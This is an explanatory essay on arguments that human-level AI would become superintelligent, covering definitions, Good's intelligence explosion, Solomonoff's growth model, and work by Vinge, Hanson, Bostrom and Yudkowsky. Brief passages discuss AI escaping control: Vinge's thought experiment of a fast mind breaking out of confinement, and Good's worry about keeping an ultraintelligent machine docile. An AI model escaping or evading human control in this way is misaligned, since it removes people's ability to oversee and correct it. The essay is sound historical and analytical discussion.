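# Why human-level AI would be expected to become superintelligent: transfer between fields and the advantages of digital minds

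## What human-level and superintelligent mean, and the argument from one to the other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in virtually every field. Many researchers expect AI that reaches human level to surpass it, because software has advantages that brains lack and because a capable enough machine could help design its successors. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Someone can accept some steps of the argument and reject others, and much also depends on how demanding the two definitions are.

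### Human level

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that would rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The phrase has since acquired several related meanings, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people using different definitions.

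Most definitions compare the machine with a person, but they differ on which person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and one expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces: a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

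In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "competent" rung, but that rung is measured against people skilled at the task, and the median adult cannot program at all. The difference matters because in the last step of the argument the machine helps with AI research, which takes a researcher's skills.

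Burnell and colleagues propose a way to measure AI systems against people. They divide cognition into ten faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition) and compare a system's performance on each with that of a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the sample's median on all ten does at least as well as half of these people on each one. They measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware. A machine could therefore be at the human median on every faculty and still do a person's day of work in an hour.

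### Superintelligence

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at nearly everything, and it counted scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among the abilities required. It left open whether such an intellect would be conscious. Most people now cite the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under which an intellect qualifies if it thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest".

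The word "virtually" is there because performance in some fields has an upper limit. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe forces a draw, so no intellect can beat a careful child. In *Superintelligent*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) therefore grades performance in each field from subhuman to optimal, and requires a superintelligence to be either significantly better than all humans or as good as possible.

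Bostrom compares superintelligence with individual humans, and in 1998 he explicitly excluded groups. A company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he did not count it as an intellect, and it is worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Genewein and colleagues instead compare artificial superintelligence (ASI) with groups. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it takes a tenth of the time or less. A group that size is roughly a whole research field or a large corporation. The ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies.

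The experts in this contest have only the technology and culture of 2010. Without a cut-off like this, they could always win by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered, but decided against, a possibly stricter definition under which a machine counts as superintelligent once a large group of people can no longer improve its performance.

Bostrom's bar for superintelligence is much lower than theirs. A machine that worked at expert level in every field at once would surpass any person who has ever lived, yet a large laboratory could still outdo it in the laboratory's own speciality. An argument could show that human-level AI would lead to such a machine without showing that it would go further, and whether that machine counted as superintelligent would depend on the definition used.

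### A scale with no mark at the human level

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter also tried to define intelligence without referring to people. They couldn't use IQ, because it ranks people within a human population, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed an absolute measure based on how well an agent does on average over all the tasks that a computer could in principle set it.

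The agent acts, the task returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. In one example, two coins are tossed and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a bright player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess. Nearly any game, puzzle or job can be described this way. The agent's score is its expected reward averaged over every such task, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a task halves the task's weight.

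The resulting order is mostly what one would hope for. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, ranks highest. It considers every computable hypothesis about its situation and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

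A human falls somewhere between the random agent and AIXI on this scale, and nothing about the scale changes at that point. Genewein and colleagues adopt the idea of a continuum but not the score itself. This means they don't need an exact threshold for AGI or ASI, only a large gap between the two.

This removes one reason for expecting machines to stop at the human level. It doesn't tell us how hard the scale is to climb, and brute-force methods for approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues also admit that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. Training data could still make the human level special. If machines get their concepts from human writing, they may be unable to form concepts that no human has had. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and treat its importance as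 an open question. It is probably the best available reason to expect a plateau near the human level rather than at some arbitrary height.

### How developers train, store and run a model

The leading general-purpose systems are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold what the model has learned. Nobody writes the weights by hand. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next token (a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety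 Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and working computer code.

Training a model produces a very large file. Running the model means loading that file onto chips and giving it a text to respond to. Recent models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each running instance is a copy, and it starts with exactly the same knowledge and skill as the others. Making another copy requires more chips but no further training, whereas a second human surgeon takes as long to train as the first.

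The weights ordinarily stay fixed while the model runs, which is convenient but also a weakness. If one copy works out something useful, neither it nor the other copies will know it the next day unless somebody saves the record and makes it available to them or trains the model on it. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as practical limitations of today's models.

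### The argument in six steps

Suppose, then, that AGI exists and that it is software of roughly this kind.

1. The machine has general ability. It can do most of the cognitive work that a typical person can, including the learning of new skills, so any further advantage it has will apply almost everywhere. Deep Blue's advantages applied to one game.
2. It carries knowledge between fields. A person has time to master one or two. A single set of weights can hold medicine, law, chemistry and programming together, and if the machine can use what it learned in one field to do better in another (cross-domain transfer), it can make connections that specialists miss because no specialist has both halves.
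3. It infers more and perceives more. Inference here means drawing conclusions from evidence, and there is no reason to think that people extract everything their evidence contains. Software can also take in kinds and quantities of data that human senses cannot; current language models ingest several books in seconds.
4. It thinks faster. Engineers can move a program to quicker hardware, and nobody can do that with a brain. Bostrom, writing for the website Edge in 2009, put the speed advantage of an artificial neuron at a factor of a million.
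5. Its operators can copy it, and the copies can share what they learn. A new copy starts work fully educated. Copies with the same design can pool even the raw adjustments to their weights, which is a bit like colleagues merging their memories overnight.
6. It feeds back into AI research. Designing AI systems is cognitive work too, so the machine can help to build a better machine, which can then help more.

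Transfer, inference, speed and copying are independent of one another, so the argument still holds if one of them turns out weaker than expected. Feedback, however, requires a machine that is already good at research, and it multiplies the gains from the other four.

These advantages are not equally certain. Speed and copying follow almost directly from the machine's being software, though how much they help is an open question. Transfer and inference need evidence from actual systems, because a machine could know two fields thoroughly and never connect them. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues discuss, even counts a machine's capacity to take in data as a disadvantage. He argues that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with the rate at which they think, so they have to compress what they know into abstractions and deep models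 of the world. A machine without that limit may not need such abstractions, and may never become able to form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data does seem to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. Shared learning is also limited, because a copy that studies the record of another copy's decisions cannot always work out what caused what, as it might have by acting itself.

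### More copies or better designs

The six steps contain two different routes to superintelligence. One is to run more and faster copies of the same mind, and the other is to design a better mind. (Bostrom's 2014 book divides the first route into speed and numbers, and so arrives at three forms of superintelligence.)

Running more copies of a system requires chips and electricity but no new discovery. Genewein and colleagues point out, however, that this leaves each copy exactly as intelligent as before, so any gain has to come from how the copies work together. That gain depends on the problem. A thousand copies can read a thousand papers at once, but when a task has a thousand steps and each step needs the result of the last, they cannot finish it sooner than one copy can. Only faster copies help with such tasks. Identical copies presumably also share their blind spots.

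Better designs could come from larger models, new kinds of algorithm, or AI systems that do the designing. This route is much harder to forecast, but Bostrom thought in 2009 that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory.

Which route is needed depends on the standard for superintelligence. An AGI at the level of a median person, sped up a thousandfold and copied a million times, would outproduce any individual at many jobs. It is much less clear that these copies, however fast and tireless, would beat ten thousand physicists at physics. To meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, the AGI would probably have to start well above the median in the relevant skills or improve its own design.

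### Whether, and how fast

Someone can be confident that machines will pass the human level and still doubt that they will do it quickly. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people, of whom 170 replied. The survey asked them to assume that human-level machines exist and estimate the probability that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. They were 5% and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers, and 15% and 90% among participants in AGI conferences. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so the overall figures do not fairly represent the field, but every group gave a much higher probability for thirty years than for two.

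Genewein and colleagues also separate these questions. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count, and they say that nobody can yet reliably forecast the pace. The pace depends on how strongly diminishing returns offset the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, both grow exponentially. AI systems that speed up AI research could raise the growth rate itself. An "intelligence explosion" is a claim about this acceleration, in addition to the claim that machines will surpass people.

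There will probably never be a day when machine and person are equal, though the term "human-level" suggests one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. These gaps also change over time. The report, with evidence up to December 2025, still listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things general-purpose AI could not do. Genewein and colleagues' list of more recent AI results includes a November 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

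On a test like that of Burnell and colleagues, a system matches the median person in every faculty only when its weakest faculty reaches that level. By then, its strongest may have surpassed every human's for years. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Current systems' strengths include mathematics and programming, which AI research uses heavily, so the feedback in the sixth step could begin before any machine meets the definition of AGI.

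## 1965 to 1985: Good's intelligence explosion and Solomonoff's calculation

From the start, the argument included AI feeding back into AI research. I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, described an "explosion" in a 1958 lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good gave no equations, but twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, supplied two in a short paper that also described several of the advantages of digital minds.

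### Good's argument and what it assumes

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design machines better than any person could. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

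Good's argument leaves some gaps. He compares the machine with one person, but no one person designs a computer. A machine could be a better designer than anybody alive and still be worse than the thousands of engineers who together built it. Its work would then add to theirs without replacing it.

The argument also needs the improvement to repeat, with the first machine building a second, which builds a third, and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left this implicit. But the gains might shrink with each redesign. If the first adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on, every machine is better than the one that designed it, yet the total gain never reaches two units.

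Good also did not say how long a redesign takes. In a note to an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. If each new machine took twenty years to design and build, people might still end up far behind the machines, but progress would be too slow to be called an explosion.

Good considered a machine that refuses to design a better one, as in a science fiction story where the machine did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He was less sure about control, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on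 building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and he still expected the machines to take over.

### From human level to ultraintelligence

Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine, so it doesn't show that a machine at the human level would surpass that level. He had a separate, much less famous argument that it would.

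B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

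Good doesn't explain in the 1965 paper why the price should only double, but he gives a reason in the 1962 chapter. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years were in human form. Good therefore suggested that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would then cost many times more than the lizard, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

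This is suggestive at best. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so the time it took may be a poor guide to the effort an engineer would need. Good noted that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. That would explain why people aren't much cleverer than they are, but he preferred to explain it by two limits that would not apply to a computer. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads may be as large as a body can carry.

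He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information but uninspired, though he thought this unlikely. In a note in the same chapter, an editor adds that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

### Why a million-fold speed advantage would not be enough

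Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he did not think this would be enough. The human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions between neurons that carry signals). The neurons all work at the same time, while the computers of the 1960s did essentially one thing after another. A single processor a million times faster than a neuron could do the work of a million neurons by handling them one at a time. It would still be too slow by a factor of five thousand, even without counting the synapses.

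So the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts active at once. Good saw memory as another reason for this. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many. Finding the right statement quickly was harder, and he guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could do it as well as the brain.

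He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of its operations to make up for this. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer. But he assumed a very large artificial neural network, trained by reward and punishment, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking the artificial neurons. Engineers later built systems much like this, but without the radio transmitters.

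The same caution applies to Bostrom's 2009 figure of a million, which was also for a single artificial neuron. How much faster a whole mind would think depends on how many of its neurons the hardware can update at once.

### Good's dates

Good's forecasts were wrong. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant sometime between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 he said 1993, give or take a decade, according to a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts.

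Good's wrong guess about when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive does not necessarily undermine his argument about what it would do, but it is a reason to put less trust in his claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level intelligence. He based his dates largely on the number of neurons and the price and speed of components, and he evidently misjudged how much he could infer from them. His claim about cost depends on a similar judgement.

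Another of his expectations has failed. In the lecture he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size, and that there would then be only a very short period between having no very good machines and having a great many. Language models were useful while they still failed at some basic tasks.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history of the field into seven milestones. Milestone A was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where modern AI research began. B is a general theory of problem solving, C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and D is a machine that can read almost any English text and store most of the content in a form it can use. The last three are levels of ability:

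- **E:** a machine with general problem-solving ability near that of a human, in the areas for which it was designed (presumably mathematics, science and industry).
- **F:** a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community.
- **G:** a machine with many times the capacity of that community.

E is narrower than AGI because it covers only some fields. F addresses the first gap in Good's argument because it compares the machine with all the people who advance computing, not just the cleverest of them.

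Getting from E to F mostly means copying the first E machine. Solomonoff saw that only this first machine would be expensive to train, since its memory could be transferred to the others. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for the progress of computer science, so about ten thousand copies should be enough to reach F. He estimated that building them should not take much more than ten years.

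He also listed things that machines could do but no human or group of humans could. Designers could build machines that take in light, radar, sound, radio and telephone signals very rapidly. He expected this to be invaluable for predicting the weather and for running very large projects, such as space programmes.

In some afterthoughts at the end of the paper, Solomonoff wrote that it is better to have "two experts in the same head" than in the same room. Two scientists who work separately get about twice as much done as one. They get far more done if they communicate very well, but they have to communicate mostly in words, and neither has much access to the non-verbal concepts the other thinks with. The parts of a single large machine could share everything in full detail. Solomonoff concluded that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive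 at science. Good had made a similar point in 1962, when he said that machines could link up and act as one, unlike human committees, which have to rely on speech.

Solomonoff offered no evidence for this, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how much learning one field helps a model in another. Economists often assume the opposite about human researchers, that doubling their number less than doubles their output because they duplicate one another's work.

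### Solomonoff's equations

The model follows two quantities over time. The first, c, is the size of the research community, including both people and machines. The human community counts as 1 and stays constant. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, which is set to 1 at the start. The two equations are:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to the yearly spending on machine researchers, R, times the computing power each dollar buys. If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff assumed that people alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which makes the constant of proportionality, A, equal to (ln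 2)/4, or about 0.173. If machines double the community, the halving time falls to two years.

To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first. The x cancels, which leaves dx/dc = Ac/R. Adding up from the starting point, where both c and x are 1, gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this back into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to c², so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The times for infinitely many doublings therefore add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, and c reaches infinity on a definite date. With exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so c is finite on every date.

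The waiting time is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff's published figures are each about a tenth of a year higher than direct integration gives, presumably because he approximated the answer numerically.

| Spending (R) | Time to buy the equivalent of the human community at starting prices | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|---|
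| 1 | 1 year | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times longer, because the price keeps falling in the meantime.

The middle row was Solomonoff's own scenario. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. If computing became a thousand times cheaper in forty years, the same machines would cost 100 million dollars in 2025, the year his calculation starts. Spending ten million dollars a year makes R equal to 0.1, and the infinity comes in about 2036.

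Most of the growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, c takes 5.3 years to reach 2, when the machines match the human community. It reaches 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9, about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

The model can also separate the effect of copying from that of feedback. If the machines do no research on computing, costs go on halving every four years. The machines then match the human community after 5.8 years, only slightly later than before, but c takes about thirty years to reach 100. In this model, falling prices and copying are enough to take machines past the human research community, and feedback mainly determines how soon they are far past it.

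### Why the result is not a forecast

Solomonoff's four-year halving time was for the cost of hardware. Better algorithms also make machine research cheaper, so the total cost could fall faster. To illustrate how much the wait depends on A, if the total cost fell fourfold a year, A would be ln 4, or 1.386, and with R still at 0.1 the wait would shrink from eleven years to about two and a half.

The second equation has no diminishing returns, so a researcher adds the same percentage to computing power per dollar however advanced the technology already is. In reality, as Ord notes, keeping up the exponential improvement in chips has taken more and more labour and capital, and physics sets an ultimate limit. Models from 2024 onwards include diminishing returns, and their results depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish.

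The equations also leave out the time needed to build anything. When c reaches 100, the cost of computing halves every fifteen days, and no chip factory can adopt new technology that often. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round, though it could still grow faster than any exponential.

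Solomonoff knew that the infinity was not real. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, defends such models by arguing that they can describe growth well until some factor they leave out becomes important.

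But Solomonoff still relied on the least trustworthy part of the curve. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" but that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years seemed very likely, and that this would be milestone G. The model reaches a hundredfold only in the last few weeks. If the equations failed a year earlier, the community would have grown about tenfold.

The model also assumes that E, the point when machines reach near-human ability, has already happened. Sandberg points out that the growth it describes starts only then, because less capable machines add little to the research community. Cheap hardware alone would not be enough to start it.

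### Solomonoff's dates and what happened

Solomonoff thought B could take 1 to 50 years, but that 2 to 25 was much more likely. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years after that. If his more likely estimates were right, E would arrive between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s.

*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) counted B and C, as it interpreted them, as achieved, but not D, which language models have since reached. Solomonoff had called B the critical bottleneck, yet developers built these models without first agreeing on a general theory of problem solving. He was right, though, that a machine would have to learn the meanings of English words, which he argued vary too subtly with context for anyone to program them all in.

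In mathematics, AI systems have also reached E, slightly later than Solomonoff's likelier range, as the November 2026 proof about quantum speed-ups shows. They have not reached F. Ord wrote in August 2026 that AI was helping to write the code for new systems and running experiments to improve them, and that companies were talking of handing over more and more of the work.

The 2025 starting date therefore looks like a remarkably good guess, but it owed a lot to luck. In his afterthoughts, Solomonoff said that his estimate for the cost of brain-equivalent hardware might be three to ten times too low. With costs halving every four years, that would delay the start by six to thirteen years. He expected a second error to offset this one, because his point about two experts in one head meant that far fewer than ten thousand machines might be enough.

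## 1993 to 2008: Thought experiments about fast, copied and better-reasoning minds

Solomonoff's 1985 growth model counted ten times the computing power as ten times as many researchers. It didn't consider what kind of mind the hardware was running. Over the next two decades, a few writers examined the advantages of digital minds separately and asked how much each would matter. They had no capable systems to measure, so they mostly argued from imagined cases.

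### A faster mind and a better one

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind equivalent to a human's but faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He found the latter hard to describe, but he expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

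Vinge thought even the weak form could be dangerous. He argued that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine, and asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be 32 seconds for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out.

But he thought the strong form mattered more, and to illustrate the difference he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give it any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. The dog would presumably learn a lot about the things dogs can learn, but it wouldn't learn algebra, because extra time doesn't supply an ability that the mind's design lacks.

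The example doesn't show whether people are in the dog's position. Unlike a dog, a person can write down a result and build on it later. As Yudkowsky notes in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), human culture grew explosively while human brains stayed essentially the same. People got from stone tools to general relativity with more time but no better brains.

That took many people, though, and every generation brought new minds. Vinge doubted that one mind could keep it up. In a passage about immortality, he wrote that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. Such a mind running at a million times human speed would reach that point in a day or two.

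It is also unclear whether any mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram holds that, above some low threshold, all computing systems can produce behaviour of the same maximum sophistication. People might already be past the only threshold that matters if thinking involved nothing more than this. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram points out that brains do a particular kind of computing, which turns large amounts of sensory data into decisions about what to do next. A much bigger brain might still do that in ways ours cannot.

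Speed has a more practical limit, because the outside world does not speed up with the mind. A one-day experiment would seem to last about 2,700 years to a mind running a million times faster than a person's. Weak superhumanity is therefore most useful in fields such as mathematics and programming, where most of the work is thinking.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he had little doubt that it would follow shortly after human-level machines. But he acknowledged that he might be wrong if single neurons compute much more than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off because nobody could automate the design work, and no runaway would occur. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition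 that takes years and has no agreed beginning or end.

### Copying a trained worker

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined engineers scanning a person's brain, modelling each small part and how it affects its neighbours, and running the model on a computer, all before anyone has worked out how to design an intelligent machine. He called the result an upload. The engineers would not need to understand how the brain produces thought, just as a programmer can move software to a new type of computer without understanding what the software does.

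Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions and no job, but it would already know contract law, so it could earn a lawyer's wage at once. If that wage covers a life the copy would consider worth living, the lawyer may well agree to be copied. If the wage is higher still, nobody needs to pay for the copy, because it can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

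The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it approaches the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. A few willing uploads are enough for this to happen. Much of the profession would then consist of copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

The supply of uploaded lawyers can grow as fast as factories can build computers, if lenders will finance the computers. In a profession where no upload is trained, one could learn the job and then be copied. The copies would share the cost of the training, much as buyers of software share the cost of writing it.

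None of these copies is cleverer than the person the engineers scanned. Copying makes this world's economy far larger than the human one, but it does not create a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires a single intellect. It is harder to say whether the copies could together outperform a large organisation of different people. Hanson thought that a family of copies might do badly in creative work because they would all think alike, but he expected them to do well in fields such as contract law, where standardised workers might have an advantage. Yudkowsky makes the related point that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

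Hanson was also cautious about speed. He calculated that an upload 260 times faster than a person could have a body seven millimetres tall that moved as quickly as it thought. But people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and an upload's first colleagues would be ordinary humans. He thought that being much faster than everyone else might not be worth the cost of the hardware until whole communities of uploads ran at high speed. He also suspected that an upload might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Its owners could then restart it from a backup saved when it was young.

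The premise that uploads come first now looks wrong. In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved toward human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, which implied that the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Language models have since covered much of that distance, and nobody has uploaded a human brain.

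The argument about copying still applies to language models, because it depends only on the worker being software. If anything, it is stronger for them. An upload has a say in whether to make copies, and won't do so if the pay is too low. The company that owns a language model decides whether to copy it, so the price of the model's work can fall to the cost of chips and electricity.

### Why Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI

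In the essay where he defined superintelligence, first written in 1997, Bostrom also argued briefly that human-level AI would soon be followed by something better. Part of his argument requires no progress in software. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, the same program will run eight times as fast after four and a half years. He called a mind with human abilities and much greater speed "weak superintelligence", which is the same idea as Vinge's "weak superhumanity".

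But it falls short of his own definition of superintelligence, because thinking eight times as fast would not make an average person more creative than the best scientists.

The doubling argument also requires each processor to get faster. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM was planning a supercomputer that would get its power from a huge number of processors working in parallel rather than from dramatically faster ones. A brain-like program can use many processors because its units all work at the same time. But once every unit has its own processor, adding more can only run a bigger mind or more copies.

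Bostrom's argument about skills is stronger. If one AI becomes outstanding in some field, others can load its program or weights and immediately be just as good. Hanson wrote about copying whole workers as uploads, whereas Bostrom also considered moving a single skill from one artificial mind to another. He concluded that the achievements of artificial minds add up in a way that human achievements mostly do not. He said that combining the best parts of several minds in one would depend on how far their designers had built them from standard modules.

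Finally, Bostrom argued that machines would help to build better machines, and that funding would rise because improvements would become so valuable. He gave this feedback loop only a few sentences and didn't say how strong it would be. Similar loops already exist without causing explosive growth. *Fund UberTool?* points out that toolmakers use tools to improve other tools, which then help to improve the first ones. Such cycles contribute to growth, but bursts of rapid mutual improvement have usually run out quickly. A human-level AI would be unusual because it could in principle help with every step of the cycle, but that doesn't establish how much each round would gain.

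Bostrom concluded that superintelligence would soon be technologically feasible. He acknowledged that strong political opposition might arise as machines approached the human level, but doubted it would prevail. In 2008 he added that he had meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, without denying that there was also a case against it. He put the probability of superintelligence by that date at less than 50%.

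### A built-in sense for code

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper considers an advantage that doesn't come from speed or copying. Evolution determined which things people understand at a glance and which they have to reason through laboriously. For example, we recognise a face instantly but have to work through a computer program line by line.

Yudkowsky thinks the main job of a sense is to pick out what stays the same. If you tip a chess pawn slightly, the signal from every light receptor in your eye may change, yet you see the same pawn at a different angle. You don't have to work this out, because layers of the visual system have already turned patches of light into edges, surfaces and finally an object. Colour vision similarly compensates for changes in daylight. Measurements in 622 conditions showed that daylight varies in just three independent ways, and three colour channels are enough to correct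 for them, so a shirt looks the same colour at noon and at sunset.

He proposed giving an AI a sense like this for computer code, which he called a "codic cortex". In an earlier mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) said he intended the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The codic cortex would notice simple features in code and then larger features made of these, as the visual cortex does with an image, but it would not design programs.

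His test uses the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program finds the tenth number by calling itself to find the ninth and the eighth, each of which it finds the same way. Another starts at the beginning and keeps adding the last two numbers. The programs look very different, and a programmer has to reason to see that they give the same answers. A mind with a codic cortex would directly see one algorithm from two angles, as with the tipped pawn.

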